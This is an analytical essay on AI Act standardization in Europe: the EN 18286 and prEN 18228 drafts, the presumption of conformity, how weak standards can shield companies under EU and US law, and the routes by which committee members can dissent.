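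EN 18286 requires providers to document a strategy for complying with the Act and to have procedures for monitoring systems after release, reporting serious incidents and managing suppliers. Lewis and colleagues had warned that standards bodies' rules and lack of democratic legitimacy confined fundamental rights to non-binding technical reports. EN 18286 goes further, because its main clauses require a system that protects those rights, but its guidance on consulting affected people about their rights is in an "informative" annex, which sets no requirements.

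Organizations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 could comment on the draft, as could national bodies. Smith counted 17 such organizations in a newsletter post, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN can skip the formal vote when the enquiry leads to no technical changes. It held one for this standard, so the final text probably differs from the draft in places.

Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of their work, because an annex to the EN 18286 draft maps the two standards onto each other. In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC also opened an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard, although the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness noted that it did not cover all the Act's quality management requirements.

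### How much of the change came from outside experts

The difference between the two committees suggests that the law mattered a great deal. The international definition of risk reportedly went unchallenged in SC 42 until JTC 21 had to apply it under the Act. Many experts sit on both committees, so the change in setting may have mattered more than any change in membership. But insiders also described JTC 21 as more diverse than SC 42, so the comparison does not fully separate the law's effect from the members'.

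It is also unclear who led the resistance. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people for its account but did not name the experts who objected. They could have been academics, consumer representatives or engineers from smaller companies. Hennessy and Mügge support the account with two interviews with JTC 21 members, but they also rely partly on Corporate Europe Observatory. Their study used more than fifty documents and ten interviews, all off the record, which makes the findings hard for others to check.

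If nobody in JTC 21 had resisted, the committee might have offered ISO/IEC 42001 as the harmonized standard, and the Commission would probably have refused to cite it. The Commission's research service had already concluded in 2023 that important parts of the international work did not fully match the Act. So even without outside experts, the law and the Commission might well have kept ISO/IEC 42001 from giving a presumption of conformity, though perhaps later.

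The experts probably had more influence over what replaced it. Commission officials do not draft standards, so someone in JTC 21 had to write wording that matched the Act. A good independent expert could have achieved most at this stage, but there is little public evidence of who wrote what. CEN-CENELEC credited ANEC's experts with "advocating for clear requirements", but did not identify a clause they had changed.

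One definition in the EN 18286 draft shows why influence is hard to trace. Under it, providers assessing how severe a risk to fundamental rights is should consider whether the people at risk are under 18. The children's rights group 5Rights participates in JTC 21 and would presumably want such wording. But Article 9 of the AI Act already requires providers to consider adverse effects on people under 18, so the committee might have included it anyway.

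Researchers could separate the two effects if they had the successive drafts, the comments on each and the commenters' names. Working documents are confidential, so outsiders mostly have to rely on interviews and published drafts.

### What interviews and studies of comments add

Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for the thesis and found large differences in their experiences. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they lacked time and money. Many technical specialists were unsure how to handle the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights, which suggests that a committee could use more people who understand these subjects. Gornet warned that JTC 21's "trustworthiness framework", which covers matters such as human oversight and accuracy, might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

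These interviews help explain why outsiders may have less influence, but they do not measure how much influence outsiders have. A member may lose most arguments but win the most important one, or be satisfied despite having changed very little. Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, before EN 18286 and the risk management standard reached public enquiry.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 study, which found prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, is older still. It appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act and before JTC 21 had much text to influence. It is now most useful as a record of the problems that ANEC's task force and other later efforts were supposed to address.

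A Commission policymaker gave Hennessy and Mügge a more encouraging account, saying that people win in standard-setting through substance, knowledge and argument, not political pressure. That may not hold for a safety researcher with good evidence, because the policymaker was explaining how the Commission itself gains influence, and a committee has a strong incentive to find an argument persuasive when it comes from the institution that decides whether to cite its standard.

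US rulemaking, in which federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments, provides better quantitative evidence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared the changes commenters requested with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final rules. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not others. Businesses also had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

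The European public enquiry is similar, since outsiders comment on a nearly finished text and somebody else decides what to change. A consumer group may be in an even weaker position there, because company experts can sit on the committee that handles the comments, whereas a US agency's own officials write the final rule. But the study was observational, and businesses may have submitted better technical information or asked for changes that agencies already wanted. It also looked at written comments, whereas a safety researcher on a committee can answer objections and propose new wording. The results give researchers who do take part a reason to join before the enquiry.

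### The Commission's review and the risk management draft

In February 2025, Commission officials reviewed the draft AI Act standards using the same checklist they planned to apply to the finished ones. They found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the standards' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. The European Commission has published only this brief summary, so readers cannot tell which drafts were worst or whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed. By then, neither the companies nor the outside experts on JTC 21 had produced a set of drafts that satisfied the Commission.

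One item on the checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the provider's competence or resources. The ISO/IEC 42001 dispute centered on the same distinction. This item is an awkward fit for a risk management standard, because the AI Act itself requires providers to run a risk management system, and such a system depends on the people who operate it.

JTC 21 finished its draft of that standard, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC. The Commission had promised to assess all the requested standards before their public enquiries, which is earlier than usual and lets the committee fix problems before the vote. The assessment is not fully independent, because Commission officials had already been advising the working groups. An outside assessor who took no part in the drafting could check whether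 an unsafe system would meet the standard.

The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. Germany's comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the committee may still change the text.

The draft applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which settles the old argument about whose risk counts. A provider must decide in advance what risk is acceptable, identify hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The provider must then reduce the risks, test the system, evaluate the remaining risk and keep collecting information after release. Much of this follows established product safety practice, including the standard for medical devices.

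But the draft sets no acceptable levels of risk and requires providers to set their own objective criteria. The annexes on evidence for these criteria and on fundamental rights are both informative, so providers don't have to follow them.

The definition of "state of the art" covers generally accepted good practice and does not necessarily include the latest research that is still experimental, which may disappoint safety researchers who design new tests. A provider could argue that it need not use a promising new test for dangerous behavior until the field has accepted it. This protects companies from having to adopt unproven methods, but it also means standards will lag behind the research.

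The working group set aside outside contributions to its risk catalogue, which drew on Isabel Barberá's threat library, to finish prEN 18228 sooner. It planned to return to them in 2026. The draft does have an informative annex with examples of hazards and harms, which may include some of their ideas.

Wording can also move or disappear between drafts. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took its definition of "verification" from an earlier version of prEN 18228. A note to that definition listed ways to check that a provider had dealt with risks to fundamental rights, including consulting affected people and having independent experts review the work. The definition in the May 2026 version of prEN 18228 no longer has this note. The committee may have moved the advice elsewhere, and a note would not have required anyone to follow it. Still, a safety researcher who got such a note added would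 need to keep checking the drafts until publication.

### How weak the texts are

Here, a standard is weak if a provider can meet it without reducing the risk it is supposed to address. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 15% of qualified applicants over 50 but only 5% of younger ones.

Under the October draft of EN 18286, a provider needs a strategy for meeting the Act's requirements on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. It can follow harmonized standards, other standards or its own technical solution, as long as the approach complies with the Act. A provider that knows its system breaks the law therefore cannot pass by documenting that fact. But EN 18286 leaves the choice of test and the acceptable error rate to the provider or to other standards, and the Commission has not yet cited any of those standards for the AI Act. A careless provider could choose an easy test, follow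 its procedures and never discover that its system breaks the law.

EN 18286 is weak if a provider uses it alone to control discrimination, though it is meant to be used alongside the other standards. It still suits the Act better than ISO/IEC 42001 because it makes the provider responsible for harm to applicants and for legal compliance.

The risk management draft should make the problem harder to miss, since the provider has to look for hazards and estimate their effects. Whether the system passes depends on the limit the provider has chosen. It fails if the provider accepts no more than 10% wrongful rejections in any age group, but passes unchanged if the provider accepts 20%. According to a note in the draft, checking conformity includes checking that the overall remaining risk is acceptable, but the provider also sets the criteria for that.

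An assessor could reject a 20% limit as unreasonable. But Lewis and colleagues note that providers can certify their own compliance for most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, with an exception for remote biometric identification. So prEN 18228 is weak where it lets a provider decide how much risk to accept, unless the Commission, a market surveillance authority or a later draft restricts that choice. It is considerably stronger when a provider sets a strict limit and keeps to it.

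Instead of asking the committee to set the limit itself, a safety researcher might do better to ask for a "shall" clause requiring providers to justify their limits to someone outside the company. Deciding how much discrimination is acceptable is a political choice, and many critics of JTC 21 think private standards bodies should not make it. An industry-heavy committee might also choose a lenient number, which would then carry a presumption of conformity.

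## Whether conforming to a weak standard protects a company

In the worked model, *H* is the loss when people accept a weak standard instead of something stronger. The loss is greater if the standard is also a compliance shield, meaning that a company can cite its conformity to defend itself against regulators, courts or critics. How well this protects the company depends on the law. A company might escape a fine in Europe and still lose a lawsuit in the United States over the same fault.

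### What the EU presumes

The AI Act's formal protection for companies that follow a standard is the presumption of conformity in Article 40. It applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*), so a standard that covers only logging gives no protection on human oversight. The European Commission says in its FAQ that each cited standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the legal requirements, so companies and authorities can see which requirements the protection covers.

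An authority can rebut the presumption, but the European Commission made this less clear when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

The presumption has helped a manufacturer in court. In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), the EU's General Court annulled a Commission decision that had backed a Latvian ban on selling a lawnmower. The mower followed an older standard that still gave a presumption at the time, and the Commission had wrongly judged it against a newer version.

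EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act, covers quality management systems. The duty to run such a system is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 40's presumption of conformity for those systems concerns Section 2, which deals with matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Read literally, Article 40 therefore gives a provider that follows EN 18286 no presumption about its quality management system. Lawmakers evidently assumed a wider effect, since their July 2026 amendment to Article 40 called for new standards to support a presumption of conformity with both sections. A court might give that purpose more weight than the literal wording, but none has had to decide.

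No provider of a high-risk system has yet needed the presumption of conformity in Article 40. The article has applied since August 2026, but the duties it helps providers meet do not start until December 2027.

Standards also affect who inspects a product before it goes on sale. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer that has followed harmonized standards assess its own product without an outside body. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. A full set of weak standards would therefore let some manufacturers avoid an outside check. A high-risk system that follows the AI Act's standards will also have a presumption of conformity under the EU's Machinery Regulation until that regulation has AI standards of its own.

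### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, does not have to accept a provider's claim of conformity. If it has "sufficient reason" to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check the system against all the Act's requirements, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*. The European Commission notes that the authority can examine the provider's documentation, data sets and source code. If the system breaks the law, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonized standard among the possible causes of a violation.

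Some systems may comply with the Act and still be dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 82*, the official online version of the provision on such systems, states that the national authority "shall require" the company to remove the risk, and the company must do so in every affected system it has made available in the EU. The Commission then decides whether the authority's measure was justified. Conforming to a weak standard therefore cannot keep a dangerous system on the market once an authority has found the danger and convinced the Commission of it.

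Conformity mainly protects the provider from punishment. The Act's fines are for breaking its rules, and a provider in the Article 82 situation has not broken them.

Authorities also have to notice the danger, and a provider that chose an easy test may have no record of it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to govern AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. They also think industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. An authority with few specialists will find it harder to rebut a presumption, so conforming to a standard may protect a provider more in practice than in law.

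The presumption does not decide private lawsuits. In *James Elliott Construction*, the 2016 judgment that emphasized official scrutiny of standards, an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that swelled and damaged a building. The Court of Justice held that a presumption based on a harmonized standard did not bind the Irish court when it applied ordinary sales law. The AI Act also leaves other EU consumer protection and product safety rules in place, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

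### How the Commission can narrow the shield

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it but exclude certain clauses from the presumption. In 2015 it restricted its citation of a standard for earth-moving machines because of a clause on how well the driver can see. It can also restrict or withdraw a citation later if a government or the European Parliament objects. Companies may still use the standard after that, but authorities no longer have to presume that following it meets the legal requirements.

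Once the Commission has cited a weak standard, it has less freedom to replace it. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets out when the Commission can adopt its own rules, called common specifications, because standards fall short, for example by doing too little about fundamental rights. But the Commission can do this only if it has not cited a standard covering the same requirements and does not expect to cite one soon. It would apparently have to withdraw its citation of the weak standard first. Anyone who wants a stronger text therefore has good reason to press the Commission before it cites the weak one.

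The code of practice for general-purpose models gives no presumption of conformity, and a recital in the Digital Omnibus describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited". Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing the code does not prevent an inquiry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

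| Document | Who approves it | Legal effect under the AI Act | If a provider does not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonized standard | Standards bodies, then the Commission | Presumption for the requirements it covers | It can show compliance in another way |
| Common specification | The Commission, after a committee of member states votes | The same presumption | It must justify a solution that is at least equivalent |
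| Code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate | A way to show compliance, without a presumption | It must show other adequate means of compliance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A private certification body | No presumption | Nothing follows |

### US laws that reward following a framework

The best-known American counterpart to these documents is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. Some state lawmakers have tried to give companies a legal reason to follow it.

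Colorado went furthest with its 2024 AI law, which required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company using such a system could show reasonable care by running a risk management program consistent with NIST's framework. The law also offered a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

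No company ever used these protections, because Colorado's governor signed a bill repealing and replacing the law on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the replacement drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the defenses. Companies that use automated tools in important decisions about people will instead have to make disclosures and keep records. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

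The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The repealed law offered companies protection from liability, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that obeying the new one is no defense to liability under other laws. The new law also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination with these tools.

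Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of intentional acts, such as developing an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully. A company can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized AI risk framework, but only if it also discovered its own violation through an internal review. ISO/IEC 42001 might count as such a framework, although the act does not name it.

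The Texas defense covers little of what worries safety researchers. It applies only to cases under the act. Only the state's attorney general can bring those cases, and a company first gets 60 days to fix the violation. A careless company whose system discriminates by accident would probably not have broken the act, because the act requires intent and a discriminatory effect does not prove intent by itself.

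Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act is an example of a broader defense. A business that reasonably conforms to a recognized cybersecurity framework has a defense to tort claims that its poor security caused a data breach. No state appears to have passed an equivalent for harm caused by AI systems in general. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards, but does not give them a defense for following those standards.

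### Standards as evidence of care

Where no statute provides a defense, an injured person can usually sue for negligence, but has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Judges generally let a jury hear whether the company followed a published standard or the custom of its industry, since a standard or custom suggests what other competent people thought was enough. The jury can still decide that it required too little.

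US courts decided long before AI that following common industry practice does not necessarily protect a company from liability. In a 1903 railway case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the legal standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

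If following industry custom always satisfied a company's legal duties, companies could lower those duties by all agreeing to do less. This danger clearly applies to standards that industry helps to write. Courts have traditionally given more weight to custom in medical malpractice cases, often letting the profession's normal practice define what a doctor owes a patient.

A standard can also hurt a company that ignores it, because someone the company injures can use that failure as evidence of carelessness. Even a weak standard may therefore help some victims by setting a minimum that they can show the company didn't meet.

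Conformity may count for even less in strict product liability, where the question is whether the product was defective, not how careful its maker was. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a collapsed scaffold, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could not tell the jury that the scaffold met industry standards. Other states admit such evidence, and US courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product.

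In negligence cases, the way a committee worked could affect how much a jury trusts its standard. The company's lawyer could point out that independent safety experts helped write it, and the plaintiff's lawyer could reply that most of the members came from industry.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies also use standards to reassure people who are unlikely to sue them. ISO/IEC 42001 suits this purpose because auditors can certify a company against it. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering four named AI services. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025 and presented it as independent validation that the company had a framework for identifying and reducing risks.

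Private certification bodies, not ISO, issue these certificates, and the company seeking certification pays them. Their auditors examine policies, risk assessments and records, and interview staff, to check whether the management system meets the standard within a stated scope. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditors do not test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

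The international rules for certification bodies do not allow a client to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A press release can follow these rules and still mislead a customer who does not know that the certification does not cover the product. A purchasing officer who only has to record whether a supplier is certified has little reason to ask what the certification covers.

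The audits may still do some good, because a company preparing for one might discover that nobody is responsible for investigating incidents and appoint someone. It is not known how much customers infer from a certificate, or how often one persuades them to skip their own tests.

Standards bodies can add to the confusion. On 23 July 2026, BSI, the UK's national standards body, promoted EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The Commission did not cite the standard until October, so following it gave no presumption when BSI made the claim. BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains if companies believe they need them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was more careful, calling the standard a "step towards regulatory compliance" and one part of a broader set.

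ISO/IEC 42001 may soon be harder to tell apart from the AI Act's own standards. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* shows that the project to adopt it as a European standard was still at the enquiry stage. Adoption would add "EN" to its name, as with EN 18286, but would not create a presumption of conformity unless the Commission also cited it.

### One leak detector in two legal systems

Suppose a company sells software that finds leaks in gas networks and decides which ones need urgent repair. The AI Act treats safety components in the gas supply as high-risk. The company follows cited standards that let it choose its own tests and acceptable error rate. It decides that the software may miss up to 10% of serious leaks, tests it mostly on modern plastic pipes, and finds that it misses 6%. On old cast-iron pipes it misses 25%. In 2028 the software misses a leak under a European street, and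 the explosion seriously injures two people.

The company must report the explosion as a serious incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. The authority obtains the test records and finds that the company hardly tested cast iron.

The company replies that it followed the standards and that the authority must presume it met the law. The authority can try to rebut this by arguing that the Act requires tests suited to the system's intended purpose, and that the company knew its customers had cast-iron pipes. If the argument succeeds, the company may have to pay a fine. If the authority cannot prove a violation, the company avoids the fine, but the authority can still use Article 82 to make it fix the software everywhere in the EU.

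Nobody knows how much evidence an authority will need to rebut the presumption for an AI system. A standard with a numerical limit would be easier to apply, because the authority could compare the company's results with that limit. If the standard lets the company set the limit, the authority has to argue about what the law itself requires.

The injured people could also sue in a national court. Under the reasoning in *James Elliott Construction*, the presumption would probably not bind the court if their claim rested on general national law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier for products sold after 9 December 2026, because it explicitly covers software.

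Suppose the software misses a similar leak in Ohio, and an injured resident sues the company for negligence. Ohio's cybersecurity defense does not apply to a gas explosion, and neither Colorado's law nor the Texas defense would help the company. The company can show the jury that it conformed to European standards and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is the weaker evidence because it concerns how the company manages AI, not whether the software finds leaks.

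The resident's lawyer could use a formula that Judge Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose proper tests on cast iron would have cost $300,000 and cut the chance of a $20 million explosion from 4% to 1%. The tests would have reduced the expected loss from $800,000 to $200,000, a saving of $600,000. The jury could well find that a careful company would have run them, even though no standard required it.

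Conformity might still save the company money. The resident would have a harder time arguing that the company acted recklessly, which usually matters for punitive damages, and may settle for less. No US appellate court appears to have decided how much weight ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework deserves in a negligence case about AI.

The standards could also help the resident, because they made the company document its tests, and the records show how few cast-iron pipes they included. If a safety researcher had publicly warned during the enquiry that providers could choose unrepresentative tests, the resident's lawyer could cite the warning to argue that the company should have known about the danger.

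## Whether members can dissent effectively from inside

A committee member who loses an argument can record or publish the disagreement and keep the seat. Doing so might improve the standard's text, and it might also show outsiders that the member did not endorse the result. The formal procedures are much better for improving the text than for informing outsiders, because nearly all the records they create stay inside the standards bodies.

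### The formal routes, from weakest to strongest

| Route | Who can use it | When | What it can stop | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Group members; at the enquiry, anyone in a member country | Drafting and enquiry | A clause, if the committee agrees | Members |
| Annex III opinion | ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS | Enquiry and formal vote | Nothing by itself | National voters |
| Sustained opposition | An important part of the interests concerned | Before the chair declares consensus | A draft, while the chair tries to resolve the dispute | Members |
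| National "no" vote | National standards bodies | Enquiry and formal vote | The whole standard, if enough countries join in | Members |
| Appeal | Mainly national standards bodies | After a disputed decision | That decision | Usually only members |
| Article 11 objection | An EU member state or the European Parliament | Before or after citation | The presumption of conformity, wholly or in part | The public, once the Commission decides |

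Members ordinarily disagree by submitting comments. The form that CEN and ISO committees use has columns for the clause, the objection and a proposed change, and the committee enters its decision beside them. It can reject any comment, so the wording of the proposal matters. A complaint that a hiring standard "does not protect applicants" gives the committee little to act on. If the member instead proposes a clause requiring outside approval of the provider's error limit, the committee has to explain why it prefers its own text. Members who disagree with the decision can ask the group to reconsider, as they did more than 400 times with the risk management draft.

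People outside the standards bodies have to wait for the enquiry. They can find the draft through their national body's website, but the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness warned that some national consultations close before the European deadline.

The four Annex III organizations can also submit a formal opinion, favourable or not, at both the enquiry and the formal vote, but it does not count in the result. According to slides that CEN and CENELEC showed committee officers in January 2026, national bodies see the opinion while the ballot is open and again with the results, and organizations should use it constructively and only on work in which they have taken part. ETUC, which presented part of the slides, called the opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. To influence the votes themselves, ETUC would need an expert in each of the 34 countries with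 a national member, which it does not have.

In 2024 ANEC and BEUC wrote that standards bodies often disregard civil society's views, and asked that stakeholder organizations be able to chair technical committees, not just give opinions. They also proposed a scrutiny board inside the Commission, with expertise beyond engineering, to help decide whether drafts comply with EU law. Such a board might be more receptive to a rights-based objection that a researcher's committee had rejected.

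Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules that apply to SC 42, sustained opposition can hold up a draft only if the chair thinks it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. Otherwise, the committee's leaders note it in the minutes and carry on. If the opposition meets that test, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it. They do not have to succeed, and the directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

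A safety researcher should raise an objection in a meeting with minutes, repeat it at later stages and say who else shares it. One nonprofit's expert is easy to treat as a lone voice, but the same objection is much harder to dismiss when it comes from a consumer group, a testing laboratory and two national delegations. The researcher should also name a change that would resolve the objection, since the chair can otherwise report that no compromise was possible.

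A national vote against the draft has more force, but a researcher must first persuade their national committee to cast it. Delegates to technical committee meetings represent their country, and Danish Standards (2026) requires them to follow the views and decisions that the Danish committee has adopted. A delegate who disagrees with those decisions therefore cannot argue against them on Denmark's behalf.

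National voting can also hide a large minority. Suppose 20 countries each have a committee of ten experts, and three experts on each committee think the draft is too weak to publish. If every committee follows its majority, the draft wins by 20 votes to none, although 60 of the 200 experts opposed it. If those 60 were concentrated in eight countries, they could win majorities and produce eight "no" votes, which might be enough to block the standard, depending on the countries' populations. Researchers who want to stop a text may therefore do better to concentrate in a few large countries than to spread out across many.

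Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a national body can appeal a committee's decision if it thinks the committee broke the rules or harmed public interests such as safety, health or the environment. An individual expert cannot appeal and has to persuade a national body to do so. CEN and CENELEC also have an appeals procedure.

The best-known appeals concerned Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for office documents, which went through a fast-track procedure in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. After the format was approved in a final vote in 2008, the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, largely over how the process had been run. ISO and IEC held back publication while they considered the appeals, then rejected them and published the standard that November. The appeals delayed the standard by a few months and drew a lot of publicity, but did not change its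 text.

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardization, a member state or the European Parliament can challenge a standard's legal benefit, but not the standard itself. The challenger sends the Commission a detailed explanation of how the text falls short of the law. The Commission consults experts, then decides whether to allow, restrict or withdraw the citation. The 2015 restriction on the earth-moving machinery standard followed such an objection.

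The European Commission told the Ombudsman that this power was one of the safeguards on AI standards. But a researcher cannot use it directly, and neither can ANEC or an individual member of the European Parliament. The researcher would need to convince a ministry, or the Parliament as an institution, that the standard fails to satisfy the Act, not just that a stricter standard would be better. This route has been available to challenge the citation of EN 18286 since October 2026.

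### What happens to the record of dissent

A published European standard names the technical committee that prepared it but does not list the countries' votes or the members' objections. It can include notes on national differences, but these cover matters such as conflicting national laws or local conditions, not an expert's view that a clause is unsafe. By contrast, readers of the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines could see from the footnote on long-term risks that members had disagreed.

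Readers cannot tell a text that all the experts liked from one that a third of them disliked. This matters for the legitimation argument because officials can cite "consensus" without mentioning that it can coexist with serious objections.

The working group on EN 18286 may have had little dissent to record. On 14 October 2025 it agreed unanimously on the draft it sent to enquiry, according to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness. Members can agree to send out a draft while hoping the enquiry will improve it. But any member who thought the text was weak has little in the public record to point to, and would now have to explain the unanimous agreement. A researcher who thinks a draft is weak should ask the group to record that reservation in the minutes before agreeing to it.

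Even if the minutes record a member's dissent, the public would not see it. The minutes are kept on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, and the European Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing them. It suggested that interested people register with their national body instead. Registering gives critics access but also binds them to the members' confidentiality rules.

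EU law is unsettled on whether the public can see records of how standards are drafted. In its 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonized standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission argues that this reasoning does not cover drafts, expert contributions and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman replied that the Court had not decided whether there might be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her final decision in November did not require anyone to release the documents.

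### What a member may say in public

The European Commission, in its reply to the Ombudsman, quoted rules relevant to most of the four questions that come up when a member wants to criticize a standard publicly.

Working documents are the most restricted. Under CEN and CENELEC's regulations, they "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. A member who posts a working draft online breaks this rule even if the draft is dangerous.

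The code of conduct also protects other members' identities. It tells participants not to reveal anyone's identity or affiliation "when using information received but not included in official minutes without prior consent". This wording implies that members will use some of what they hear. The rule resembles the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what was said at a meeting but not who said it, though here a member may name colleagues who consent. The rule on working documents still applies, so this does not permit a member to describe a confidential draft.

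The quoted rules do not ban members from stating their own views. The Danish rule on following the national position applies to delegates' conduct in committee, not to what they write in a newspaper as private individuals. However, the code asks members to respect "the professional culture of European standardization". A chair who dislikes publicity could use this vague phrase against a blunt critic, though there appears to be no public case of an AI expert losing a seat over lawful criticism.

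Experts who submit text to CEN and CENELEC assign them the exploitation rights, but may still use the text for their own purposes if this "does not adversely affect the exploitation of the common work". Publishing a paragraph one has drafted seems safe, since it wouldn't reduce sales of the standard. Publishing a long contribution that became half the standard would be riskier. A researcher can avoid most of the doubt by publishing a proposal as a paper before submitting it to the committee.

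ISO's rules are broadly similar. A committee may publicize its work in general terms, but members should keep drafts and who said what confidential. CEN and CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers* also binds members to separate policies on patents, competition law and copyright, so a researcher who works for a company has more to check than one at a nonprofit.

The risk management draft, which lets providers set their own limits on acceptable risk, became public when the enquiry opened. A member could then lawfully write: "I think an outside body should approve these limits. The draft does not require it, so a provider could accept wrongly rejecting 20% of older applicants and still conform." The member could also quote the relevant clause and publish the full wording of the missing requirement. Copying the whole draft would infringe copyright, and writing that a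 named company's engineer had defeated the proposal in March would break the code of conduct.

Critics can prepare the public before a draft comes out. On 3 October 2025, ANEC held an open webinar on fundamental rights and the AI Act standards, where it presented a checklist for judging whether a standard protects consumers. When the enquiry on EN 18286 opened four weeks later, anyone could apply the checklist to the draft, and ANEC did not need to disclose the draft itself. A safety researcher could do the same with a list of failures that a good risk management standard should catch.

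The researcher's criticism will reach fewer people than the standard does, and nothing in the standard will point readers to it. The criticism can reduce *c*, the credibility that the researcher's presence lends to the text, only if it reaches the officials and buyers who would otherwise rely on that presence. A short statement sent to the Commission before it cites the standard may therefore reduce *c* more than an op-ed published afterwards.

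### The fast-track dispute of October 2025

JTC 21's members dissented most publicly over procedure. By autumn 2025 the AI Act standards were badly late, and the rules on high-risk systems were still due to apply in August 2026. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened. On CEN's board each country has one representative, while the Annex III organizations and the Commission attend as observers, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026).

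As a first step, the board postponed all new JTC 21 projects that the Commission had not requested on 30 September. The pause was to last until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. It freed people to work on the late drafts, but it also prevented researchers who lost an argument over a draft from soon starting a separate, stricter standard.

Two more decisions followed at a joint meeting on 14–16 October, one of which handed six late drafts to small drafting groups. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, the drafts concerned the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, datasets and bias. Safety researchers and rights groups have much to say on these subjects.

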